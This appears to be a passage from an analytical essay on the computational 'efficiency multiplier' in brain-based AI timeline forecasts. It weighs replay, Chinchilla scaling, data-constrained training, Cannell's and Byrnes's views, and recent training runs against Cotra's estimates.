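It fails when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, or about 17,000 tokens per parameter. After that, the model could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without that loss. The model in the example above has 100 tokens per parameter, which is much closer to the second model's ratio.

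Replay can also help without preventing all forgetting. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued training models with 4 to 35 billion parameters on legal or German text. More replay reduced forgetting, but with a fixed budget it also left less room for new text. This is another form of Byrnes's point about displaced input.

They replayed only what the model was starting to forget. The program compares the model's current loss on each old example with its loss before the update. It also estimates how much the model could still learn from each new example by comparing the model with one that has specialized in the new text. The examples with the largest differences go into the next batch. On legal text, this reduced the rise in loss on general text by 43% compared with a fixed 10% share of replay, for the same amount of new learning. The average drop on a set of tests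 was still 4.9 points, down from 6.7.

By default, the selection adds 4 FLOP per parameter to the usual 6, because the program scores two candidates for every example it trains on. It also requires training the specialized model first. *When to Review* (2026) proposes a related method that schedules old examples the way flashcard programs do, so that the ones a model forgets fastest come up more often. Both methods resemble the selective replay that Kumaran and colleagues proposed for the hippocampus.

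*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes replay as a simple method that often works, and cites models that adapted to a new language using replay and outperformed models trained from scratch. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) cites studies in which broad earlier training reduced forgetting but didn't eliminate it. The evidence on model size is mixed. Marek and colleagues found that larger models forget less when they start from the same loss, while *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which forgetting increased as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. The larger models in that study may simply have had more to forget.

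*The Finetuner's Fallacy* also found that models did better in a specialist field if their original training had included text from that field, and that no amount of replay during a later update made up for leaving it out. The benefit was largest for fields that were rare in the original text. A developer might therefore retrain a model from scratch even if updates preserved everything it knew.

### When retraining counts

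The efficiency multiplier compares the computation needed to reach adult ability, so it includes any replay and later stages of training that a machine needs to get there. It leaves out updates that only keep a finished model current, just as the lifetime figure leaves out a brain's computation after age 32.

The multiplier should include the computation used for retraining from scratch when a machine has to acquire its abilities in stages and can't keep the old ones. Suppose a developer collects the training data in ten equal parts and starts again each time a new part arrives. The runs use one tenth of the data, then two tenths, and so on, which adds up to 5.5 times the computation of a single run on all the data. A child also gets its experience in stages but never starts again, so this would raise the multiplier by a factor of 5.5. A developer who has all the data at the beginning needs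 only the single run.

Retraining matters more if "comparable ability" includes an adult's ability to keep learning on the job. A brain performs about 3e22 FLOP in a year, during which a person can learn much of a new occupation. Retraining the model in the example takes 200 times as much, while updating it with replay takes less than a hundredth as much. The update is a fair substitute only if the model learns the occupation from it as well as the person does. The experiments with legal and German text measured how well models predict such text and how much they forget, which is a much easier standard.

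## Many parameters and little data, or few parameters and much data

Replay helps a brain learn more from limited experience, and its large number of connections may help too. A person has at least 1e14 synapses and takes about 1e9 seconds to reach peak productivity, so they have at least 100,000 synapses for each of those seconds. GPT-3 had just over half a parameter for every token it trained on. Many later models have far fewer parameters per token, because small models cost less to run. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), such models are now trained on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

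### Does backpropagation pack knowledge more tightly?

In an interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, Hinton says that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and a brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots know far more. He infers that they have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". On a panel at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023), he said that networks trained by backpropagation are probably a better form of intelligence, one that couldn't evolve because it uses too much energy.

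A brain has about 100 times as many synapses as a trillion-parameter network has parameters, but if a synapse holds 4.7 bits and a parameter holds 16, the brain has only about 30 times the storage capacity. That difference is still large, but it may have little to do with the learning method.

Developers of language models have had plenty of text, but every parameter adds to the cost of each run, so they have a reason to fit as much knowledge as possible into a small network. A person has only one lifetime of experience to learn from. Extra synapses are worth having if they help the brain learn more from that experience, even if each one stores very little. When GPT-3 was new, Hinton pointed out that people have a huge number of parameters for the amount of data they get.

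In an interview published by AIhub, Hinton estimates that a person's eyes settle on something new about 10 billion times in a lifetime, which leaves at least 10,000 synapses for each glance. He used backpropagation to train a network on 60,000 handwritten digits with the same ratio of parameters to examples, which would require about 600 million parameters. His interviewer had heard from statisticians that networks with so many parameters and so little data can't work. Hinton explains that they work because of early stopping, which means ending the training before the network memorizes accidental details. Although a network like this learns by backpropagation, it stores very little knowledge per connection because there is so little to learn.

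Knowledge per connection is also different from knowledge per FLOP. Training a trillion parameters on 1e13 tokens takes 6e25 FLOP, about 60 times what a brain performs in a lifetime. If the resulting chatbot knows thousands of times as many facts as a person, it has learned more facts per FLOP. This is a better argument for a low multiplier than the number of connections, but it applies only to facts that people have written down, and a brain uses most of its computation for things other than learning such facts.

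### The Chinchilla law

A scaling law makes the trade-off between parameters and data more precise. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted their losses with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains even with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The A term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the B term is the extra loss from too little data. The formula is often called the Chinchilla law, after a model the team trained using their findings.

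The original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a published graph, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding the constants had made the predictions worse. The original constants implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was best, although Hoffmann's team had used 20 for Chinchilla itself. The corrected formula agrees with the figure of 20:

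L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

For a fixed amount of computation, 6ND, the loss is lowest when α times the A term equals β times the B term. Because α and β are nearly equal, the model's limited size and its limited data then add about the same amount to the loss.

### Putting a brain into the formula

Suppose a network has one parameter for each of 1.5e14 synapses and trains on one token for each of 1e9 seconds. The formula predicts a loss of 2.89, almost all of it from limited data and the unpredictability of text. A much smaller network can reach the same loss with more tokens:

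| | Brain-like split | Balanced split |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5e14 | 2.9e8 |
| Tokens | 1e9 | 7.0e9 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.006 | 0.548 |
| Loss from limited data | 1.064 | 0.521 |
| Total predicted loss | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| Training computation | 9e23 FLOP | 1.2e19 FLOP |

The brain-like network uses a seventh of the data and about 73,000 times the computation. Most of its parameters contribute almost nothing. With 1e12 parameters and the same billion tokens, the predicted loss would be 2.91.

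If brains followed this law, they would have evolved to use vast amounts of computation to save some scarce experience. An engineer with plenty of data could avoid that extra computation, so the multiplier would be far below 1.

The formula also limits how much data a larger network can save. Compared with a balanced network, a larger one can reduce the data needed for a given loss by a factor of at most

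((α + β)/α)^(1/β) ≈ 7.

This limit is the same for every loss, and only an infinitely large network would reach it. So a brain's size can't explain why children need so many fewer words than a well-balanced model.

The trade-off between parameters and data could explain more of the gap for a model that developers have deliberately kept small. By the same formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches a loss that a network with 1.5e14 parameters could reach with about 100 billion tokens. The larger network would use 150 times less text but about 120 times as much computation. A child hears at most about a billion words, though, so a gap of roughly 100 times in the amount of data would remain.

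### Why the example is weak evidence

A network with 290 million parameters is about a six-hundredth the size of GPT-3 and can't do most of what an adult can. If the formula in this example equates that network with a brain after a lifetime of learning, it must be leaving out most of what the brain learns.

One problem is that the calculation extrapolates far beyond Hoffmann's models, which had between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The brain-like network has around 9,000 times as many parameters as the largest of them and less data than any. The formula failed for the five models in the recovered results with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4. Some had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar computation, and Besiroglu and colleagues left all five out of their main fit. The brain-like network's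 ratio of tokens to parameters is 60,000 times lower than 0.4.

The formula also assumes that extra parameters are equally useful however much data there is. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta with hundreds of training runs and found that it was wrong. Increasing size and data together lowered the loss more than the separate effects would suggest, so parameters help less when data are scarce. They proposed raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

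L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

With k = 1, this formula is the Chinchilla law. Fitting k reduced the average error on the paper's largest runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. The Chinchilla law's errors were biggest where size and data were most out of balance, as they would be for the brain. The new formula still has a data term that extra parameters can't remove, so it also limits how much a larger network can reduce the data needed.

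A synapse also differs from a parameter. It may store fewer bits, but it belongs to a cell whose dendrites can do some computing themselves. Because most synapses are inactive at any moment, extra synapses add less computation than extra parameters would.

The choice of one token per second matters even more. In one second, a child might hear three or four words while watching a face and holding a toy. The brain's lifetime total stays at about 1e24 FLOP however one divides up its experience, because it comes from counting spikes. But the computation that a balanced network needs to match the brain-sized one depends heavily on how many tokens a second of life is worth:

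| Tokens per second of life | Computation for a balanced network | Divided by the brain's 1e24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2e19 FLOP | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 1.3e21 FLOP | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1.4e23 FLOP | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.3e25 FLOP | 13 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, or whether any row is close, so the same law can support a multiplier far below 1 or one above 10. It more reliably implies that a learner with too little data for its size uses computation inefficiently.

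### What extra computation can do when data are scarce

Developers of language models are starting to face the brain's problem of having little data for the computation available. According to Kim and colleagues, the computation used to train language models grows fourfold each year, while the amount of text on the web grows by 3%. That has made researchers more interested in how far extra computation can make up for a lack of text.

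The simplest answer is to repeat the text. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues changed the Chinchilla law so that each repetition counted for less than new text. Training on the same text up to about four times worked almost as well as training on that much new text. Their formula implied that more passes would always help at least a little, but in practice a network eventually overfits, meaning it starts to memorize the text and gets worse at predicting anything new. Kim and colleagues point out that the 2023 team knew this and left out most of the runs that overfit.

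Kim and colleagues limited their models to 200 million tokens of web text and put no limit on computation. With standard methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes. The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so that a connection stays strong only if the data keep supporting it. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With it, loss kept falling as models grew, following the formula

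loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is in billions of parameters. Even an infinitely large model would therefore have a loss of 3.43 on this text, compared with 3.75 for the best model trained by standard methods.

Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better. Such a group is called an ensemble. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size. A likely reason is that each model picks up different useful patterns from the same text. Kim and colleagues compared their methods by how much text the standard method would need to do equally well:

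| Method, using 200 million tokens | Text the standard method would need | Measured or extrapolated? |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 times as much | Measured |
| One infinitely large model | 2.29 times as much | Extrapolated |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 times as much | Measured |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 5.17 times as much | Extrapolated |

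These savings take a lot of computation. By Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb for ensembles, each of the five models would make 16 passes through the text, for a total of 1.3e20 FLOP. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a single model would have 10 million parameters and need 1.2e16 FLOP for one pass through the same text. The ensemble therefore uses about 10,000 times as much computation.

The final model doesn't have to be large. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a single model on a mixture of the generated and original text. This model was an eighth of the ensemble's size but kept 83% of the improvement. Even when the generated text came from a single model, a new model of the same size trained this way did better than the one that generated the text.

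Kim and colleagues also tried their methods on an already trained model with 3 billion parameters, which they trained further on mathematics. An ensemble of eight copies, using 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three tests. One model trained on all 73 billion tokens with the original settings averaged 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but part of it came from better settings. Smaller batches alone raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. The eight copies together process 32 billion tokens per pass, so after three passes they have processed 96 billion, more than the model trained on all the data.

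Later work mapped these diminishing returns in more detail. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, started from a formula that adds a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla law. With U different tokens and R passes, the penalty is

P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ,

where P and the exponents are fitted constants. It is zero for a single pass and grows with more passes or a larger model. With 100 million tokens, this formula implied that the best achievable loss would start to rise once a developer had more than about 1e19 FLOP to use.

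Baron and colleagues traced this odd result to two omissions. Earlier researchers hadn't adjusted settings such as weight decay for model size, and they hadn't considered ensembles. In Baron and colleagues' fit, a model ten times larger needs about 2.5 times as much weight decay, and one trained for ten times as many passes needs about 4.6 times as much. With those adjustments and ensembles, loss kept falling as computation increased. At 1e19 FLOP it was 3.27, compared with 3.35 for the earlier method. The last tenfold increase, to 1e20 FLOP, lowered it by only about 0.07, to just under 3.20.

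So extra computation can replace some missing data, but it takes a lot of it. If a brain learns like these networks, its surplus of synapses lets it learn from modestly less experience, and a machine with plenty of data could reach the same ability with less computation. That lowers the multiplier for skills that people have written about at length. A machine would lose that advantage for skills with few recorded examples, because it too would have to learn from little data.

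But none of these networks comes close to the brain's ratio of parameters to data. The highest ratio among Kim and colleagues' models was seven parameters per token, while the brain has at least 100,000 synapses per second of life. A brain might also use its spare synapses as something like an ensemble of partly independent circuits, but these experiments don't test that.

### Cannell's model: only the total matters

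Jacob Cannell, who argued that the brain is close to its physical limits, has proposed a much simpler relationship. In his model, a learner's ability is proportional to

P = C × T,

where C is the number of operations per step, which is roughly the number of connections, and T is the number of training steps. P is therefore the total training computation. A large brain that learns briefly should do as well as a small one that learns for longer, provided that both have roughly as much storage as their data require. The multiplier would be about 1, because equal computation would produce equal ability.

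Cannell's evidence is a list of brains and AI systems in order of computation:

| Learner | Training computation |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 1e11 |
| Honey bee | 1e17 |
| AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program to beat professionals | 5e20 |
| Cat | 2e21 |
| Raven | 2e22 |
| GPT-3 | 3e23 |
| Human | 1e25 |

The order looks sensible, and Cannell says he chose the examples before calculating anything. But animals with bigger brains also tend to take longer to grow up, so the list can show that total computation correlates with ability, but not that how a learner divides it between connections and time is irrelevant.

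Cannell also discusses an awkward case, the long-finned pilot whale, which has about 2.5 times as many neurons in its cortex as a person and reaches maturity about 50% faster. If its neurons have as many synapses as ours, its P should be at least as high. He suggests that the open ocean offers less to learn from and few chances to use tools, and that human culture made the difference. These explanations are reasonable, but they depend on the quality of experience, which P does not measure.

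The Chinchilla law provides a more direct test. These networks all use 9e23 FLOP, so Cannell's formula gives them the same ability:

| Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5e14 | 1e9 | 2.89 |
| 1e12 | 1.5e11 | 2.02 |
| 9.1e10 | 1.65e12 | 1.96 |
| 1e9 | 1.5e14 | 2.19 |

A loss of 2.89 means that the network typically gives the correct token a probability of about 6%, compared with 14% for a loss of 1.96. Total computation is a fair guide as long as the split between parameters and data is reasonable, since the number of parameters can change a hundredfold or more with only a moderate effect. It is a poor guide at the brain-like extreme of many parameters and little data. The experiments with scarce text are also evidence against the model, because under standard methods more computation eventually made the networks worse.

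Cannell could reply that a brain, like GPT-3, has somewhat more data than storage when both are measured in bits. He estimates that a brain stores about 1e15 bits and receives 1e16 through the senses by age 30. GPT-3's parameters hold about 3e12 bits, and its training text contains about 5e12. But most of the brain's 1e16 bits come through the eyes, and the abilities of people born blind suggest that a learner gains less from a bit of vision than from a bit of text. The brain's ratio of data to storage in bits may therefore mean little.

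The human total in Cannell's list is uncertain too. He gets 1e25 by counting synapses at their top rate, about 100 signals per second, because an ordinary network uses all its connections at every step. At their average rate of about one signal per second, 2e14 synapses would perform 2e23 operations in 1e9 seconds, slightly fewer than GPT-3's training run. The model would then imply that GPT-3 was already about as capable as a person.

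## What the arguments do to the forecast

Some arguments support a higher efficiency multiplier and others a lower one, and several describe the same cause in different ways. Most of the large numbers below come from calculations about a brain-sized network that nobody has built, so they are much less certain than the small ones.

| Mechanism | Effect on the multiplier | Rough size | Don't multiply with |
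|---|---|---|---|
| Data needs of the networks of 2020 | Raises it | 1,000, for a brain-sized network as data-hungry as GPT-3 | Priors, replay, silent neurons |
| Mostly silent neurons | Raises it, for networks that use every parameter at every step | Up to 140 | Data needs |
| Inherited priors | Raises it | Up to 11 in a video game, including learned priors; 1.4 to 1.6 for networks prepared on cellular automata | Data needs |
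| Replay | Raises it | 770, if a brain-sized network replays everything 256 times | Data needs |
| Large batches | Raises it | 2 at the critical batch size | – |
| Exact gradients | Lowers it | 1 to 10 (a guess) | Surplus synapses |
| Surplus synapses | Lowers it | Up to 73,000, if a second of life is worth one token | Exact gradients |
| Extra energy use in childhood | Lowers it | At most a quarter | – |
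| Programming the brain's algorithm directly | Lowers it | Unmeasured | Every other row, because it describes a different machine |
| Energy per operation | None | – | – |

GPT-3 may have needed 100 lifetimes of text partly because it started without a baby's priors, in which case multiplying 1,000 by 11 counts the missing priors twice. Replay is a substitute for new data, so a machine might need 100 lifetimes of experience or hundreds of passes through one lifetime, but probably not both. The 1,000 also includes a factor of 10 for a machine that does more computation per second than a brain, which already covers some of the waste from using every connection all the time. A brain with a poor learning rule may need its surplus synapses to compensate.

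Ignoring these overlaps gives absurd results. The largest figures that raise the multiplier would together increase it by a factor of more than 2 billion, and the largest that lower it would together divide it by about a million. But the savings in computation that researchers have measured in real networks on ordinary tasks are mostly factors of 2 or less. The table therefore doesn't provide a better number than Cotra's median of 1,000.

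### Training runs since 2020

Before Cotra removed the scenarios that needed the least computation, her lifetime anchor had a median of 1e27 FLOP. Companies have now trained models with about that much. The largest run in Epoch AI's list of key findings is xAI's Grok 4 (2025), at about 5e26 FLOP, or 500 times the lifetime figure of 1e24. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 1e27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He adds that this is 50 million times the 18 quintillion for GPT-1, which would be 9e26. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a higher figure of 1.3e27 for what is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, but that figure is an unconfirmed guess.

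Cotra's median was for the algorithms of 2020, so a fair comparison has to credit newer models with the progress since then. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the usual method. Researchers plot a model's ability against its training computation. A better algorithm shifts the curve, so that the same ability takes less computation, and the size of the shift is the compute efficiency gain. Then

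effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute.

If a method halves the computation needed, a run of 1e26 FLOP has an effective compute of 2e26 in terms of the old method.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. Cotra assumed gains of about 30% a year, but the data for 2020 to 2025 suggest a factor of 3 a year. Estimates for some recent language models go up to a factor of about 10 a year.

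| Model | Training computation | 2020 terms, at 1.3 times a year | At 3 times a year | At 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3e23 | 3e23 | 3e23 | 3e23 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5e26 | 1.9e27 | 1.2e29 | 5e31 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9e26 | 4.3e27 | 6.6e29 | 9e32 |

Both newer models exceed the median of 1e27 in all three columns that use 2020 terms. At 3 times a year, GPT-6 Astra exceeds it by a factor of 660.

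This test is weaker than it sounds because Cotra's distribution was wide. If we treat it as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude and allow for the scenarios she removed, roughly 40% of the lifetime anchor's probability lies above 6.6e29 FLOP. Someone who accepted her distribution shouldn't be very surprised if GPT-6 Astra falls short of transformative AI.

The conversion also assumes that algorithms improved at the same rate for every ability, which is unlikely. Training computation is only a rough guide to ability, even among models of the same year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that Grok 4 lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

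### Strong in mathematics, disputed as learners

GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. It scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It also set a record in mathematics but was behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the overall record to 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

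Whether such systems learn as people do is a separate question. Knoche notes that a leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once. He compares this to a child learning the word "zebra", which is easy because the child already recognizes animals and stripes. In *Foom & Doom 1*, his 2025 essay on how suddenly powerful AI might arrive, Byrnes considered a harder task, which is to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He wrote that no existing AI could come close to doing this, though groups of people do it with no help from anything smarter.

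The multiplier depends on which of these counts as comparable ability. If GPT-6 Astra matches an adult in the relevant sense, the multiplier for 2026 methods is at most 900, and possibly much less, because a smaller run might have been enough. If it doesn't, the multiplier is above 900. If the multiplier also fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would have been above 650,000 for 2020 methods, far more than Cotra's median.

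The upper limit on the multiplier can differ between abilities. In mathematics, GPT-6 Astra is better than almost any adult, so 900 is an upper limit. For learning a new occupation over months and remembering it, there may be no upper limit yet, because no training run has clearly produced that ability. Current methods might never produce it, however much computation they use, in which case their multiplier has no finite value.

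### What a factor of ten is worth in years

A higher multiplier delays the forecast by the time it takes effective compute to grow by the same factor:

delay in years = log(change in the multiplier) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute).

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra, and Tom Davidson in his 2023 update of her model, expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It also reports that in 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch's data and found growth by a factor of 10.7 a year.

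| Change in the multiplier | Delay at 3.6 times a year | Delay at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 years | 1.0 years |
| 1,000 times | 5.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 100,000 times | 9.0 years | 4.9 years |

So at the faster rate, Cotra's whole correction by a factor of 1,000 adds about three years to the lifetime anchor's forecast. That anchor had only 5% of the weight in her overall forecast, so removing the correction would lower her average requirement by 0.15 orders of magnitude, which would bring the forecast forward by two or three months.

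The growth of 10.7 times a year combines 3.6 times more computation with algorithms that are 3 times more efficient. (By coincidence, 3.6 was also the total that Cotra and Davidson expected.) The figure for computation fits the runs above, since GPT-6 Astra used about 3,000 times as much as GPT-3 did just over six years earlier, or 3.6 times more each year. Epoch AI gives a higher figure for leading language models, about 5 times a year. If algorithms also improved 3 times a year, tenfold growth in the total would take only about 10 months.

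### Why algorithmic progress was the larger error

In his review, Scott Alexander concludes that Cotra's main mistake was her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. That error accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close.

Cotra based her rate mostly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much computation image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The requirement fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra then chose a slower rate, partly because researchers could work directly on a narrow test but not yet on transformative AI. Later research found that measured progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Even the study's rate, about 1.7 times a year, would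 have been too slow.

An error in the growth rate shifts a forecast more when more growth remains. Alexander describes the forecast as spanning about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years if growth were 3.6 times a year but only 12 if it were 10.7. This ten-year difference is more than three times the shift from the thousandfold correction at the faster rate. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

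The two errors are closely related, because algorithmic progress is the rate at which the multiplier falls. Cotra's estimate of the multiplier's value in 2020 spanned ten orders of magnitude within one standard deviation, but she used a single best guess for how fast better algorithms would reduce it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, argued in 2022 that the forecast was overconfident because it treated quantities like algorithmic progress as fixed numbers.

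Alexander also argues that the choice of anchor made little difference, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out and the most plausible one, a brain-sized model trained on tasks that last hours to days, is near the average. Removing the others barely changes the date. This is true of the average, but the choice can matter a great deal to someone who doesn't average the anchors. Cotra's medians for her three main hypotheses range from 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP, a gap that would take almost seven years to cover even at a growth rate of 10.7 times a year.

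### Was it one bad parameter or a bad method?

One published reply to Alexander rejects his verdict that the model was nearly sound and failed because of one number. It defends an objection to Cotra's forecast from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who argued that people who don't understand how something works can't get good numbers by averaging guesses about it.

The reply's best argument concerns how errors combine. If an estimate multiplies five quantities and each is off by a factor of 2 in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of less than 5. This makes rough estimates useful for, say, the number of car dealerships in a country. Such estimates fail when one of the quantities is a wild guess, as the multiplier is. If four inputs are each off by a factor of 2 and the multiplier by 5 orders of magnitude, the total is off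 by about 5.04 orders of magnitude, so estimating the other four more carefully barely improves the result.

The critic also finds it suspicious that one anchor consists mostly of computation by tiny worms, and argues that extreme anchors that cancel each other out are no evidence for the ones in the middle. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to Alexander's calculation with the middle anchor alone, which gives nearly the same date.

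Another objection is that progress sped up because models began to do more computation while answering, which Cotra's model didn't include. The critic estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas in earlier generations it had grown about a hundredfold. Alexander accepts that the extra computation during answering was important but thinks the change was too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter adds that this computation soon becomes expensive because every answer requires it.

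Another reader suggested that social pressure had shaped the result, and that if Cotra had used a faster rate of progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date sounding reasonable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom, because there was hardly any other research on algorithmic progress. The reader answered that when Cotra shortened her timeline in 2022, she listed about five changes, and none was simply a faster rate. Those changes show that other inputs were flexible, but they are not evidence that she adjusted them to fit a date.

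The critic is largely right about the multiplier. Six years of data have corrected the estimate of the growth rate, which anyone can measure as models improve. The data have done much less to establish the multiplier's value in 2020, because nobody agrees on when a machine has reached comparable ability.

### Could one gaming GPU be enough?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that an AI with human abilities and human speed will need about as much hardware as one consumer gaming GPU (a graphics chip), even to train it from scratch. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computation that developers used for large language models in 2022. If that means GPT-4, which took about 2e25 FLOP, the new system would need 2e22, a multiplier of 0.02. In 2021 he was more cautious and gave a probability of over 25% that training would cost less than $10 million.

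He cites the human cortex as evidence that such an algorithm exists. He sees it as a mostly uniform learning system of about 100 million similar units, which starts out random and can learn anything from farming to rocket science. Nobody knows how it works, so he thinks trends for language models can't show how much computation it needs. He points out that the curve relating computation to performance already differs between transformers, the networks behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older type of network.

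The hardware estimate comes from Byrnes's earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He takes 1e14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit for the brain's computation, and an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, can perform 8.3e13 FLOP/s. He also estimates that a brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most 100 billion bits of learned information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory.

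A reader objected in the essay's comments that the 1e14 operations are scattered across a huge number of mostly inactive connections, and that GPUs handle such work differently from a brain. The card reaches its top speed only when it reuses data it has already loaded. It can read about 1e12 bytes per second from memory, so if every operation needed a different one-byte weight, it would manage about 1e12 operations per second, a hundredth of what Byrnes allows for. Byrnes would have to answer that a program needn't copy the synapses, so the dispute depends on how far learned knowledge can be compressed. The multiplier counts only FLOP, so fetching weights slowly wouldn't change it, but it could make one GPU far too slow.

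Training with 2e22 FLOP would take nearly eight years on one card running at full speed. If the algorithm can run on many cards at once, 100 cards could finish in a month, and the total computation would still be tiny by the standards of AI companies.

Knoche thinks training will take at least 1,000 times as much computation as the best consumer GPU can provide. That GPU can perform about 2.6e21 FLOP in a year, so if training lasts a year, his minimum is about 2.6e24 FLOP, a multiplier of roughly 3. He expects the real figure to be much higher, because most methods that would let machines learn from less data would need more computation than leading models use now. For example, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents based on related ones in its training text. Adding these documents gave up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text, but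 finding related documents and writing new ones took extra computation.

Knoche also thinks self-driving systems may need so many miles of practice because their networks are small. The computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has over 1,000 times as many synapses. He gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari program that replays and re-plans its experience, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

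Byrnes replies that he expects low computation mainly because of his estimate of what the brain computes, not because of sample efficiency. He agrees that the brain can coherently be seen as a vast language model whose 100 trillion parameters let it learn from little data. He rejects that view partly because brains keep learning throughout life and cortical circuits look nothing like a language model's layers. Knoche agrees that some algorithms are still missing but doesn't expect them to be very different from current ones. He thinks the known factors are enough to explain the gap in data.

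Knoche has the better case for machines built from known methods, since the ones that learn from little data have used more computation on that data. His argument doesn't set a lower limit on the computation an undiscovered algorithm would need. Byrnes's case for a multiplier near 1 is reasonable if people work out how the brain learns. A multiplier of 0.02 also requires the brain's knowledge to be highly compressible, and there is little direct evidence for that.

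A low multiplier doesn't necessarily mean an early date. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI is 5 to 25 years away, because someone first has to find the algorithm. After that, he expects the remaining research to take at most about 30 person-years, and he thinks tens of thousands of groups could afford the training. In Cotra's model, progress depends on steadily growing computation, so governments could anticipate human-level AI by counting chips. If Byrnes is right, computing trends would provide almost no warning. Knoche concludes that controls on large data centres will remain useful for regulating training, though a finished model might run on a single GPU.

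### How far below 1 could the multiplier go?

Better software might eventually need much less computation than a childhood, because a brain's learning isn't a physical limit. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, written for the research organization Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated the room for improvement. They started with 1e24 FLOP for a human lifetime and assumed that GPT-6 would train on 1e29. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as a brain's, its training would be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.

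They added another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain, because people get little data for the size of their brains, spend only a small part of their time studying, and can share knowledge only through language. Brains also work within biological limits. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

The first part now looks too large. GPT-6 Astra used about 1e27 FLOP, so by the same reasoning the gap to human learning is about 3 orders of magnitude, and the total falls to between 7 and 15. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, closing the gap to human learning would take about six years.

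The second part is much more speculative. Taken literally as multipliers, 4 to 12 orders of magnitude beyond the brain mean that a machine could reach adult ability with between 1e20 and 1e12 FLOP. A gaming GPU would need two weeks for the first and about a hundredth of a second for the second. An advantage of 12 orders of magnitude is very hard to believe, because it would leave 10 operations to learn each bit even if an adult's knowledge comes to only 100 billion bits, as Byrnes estimates.

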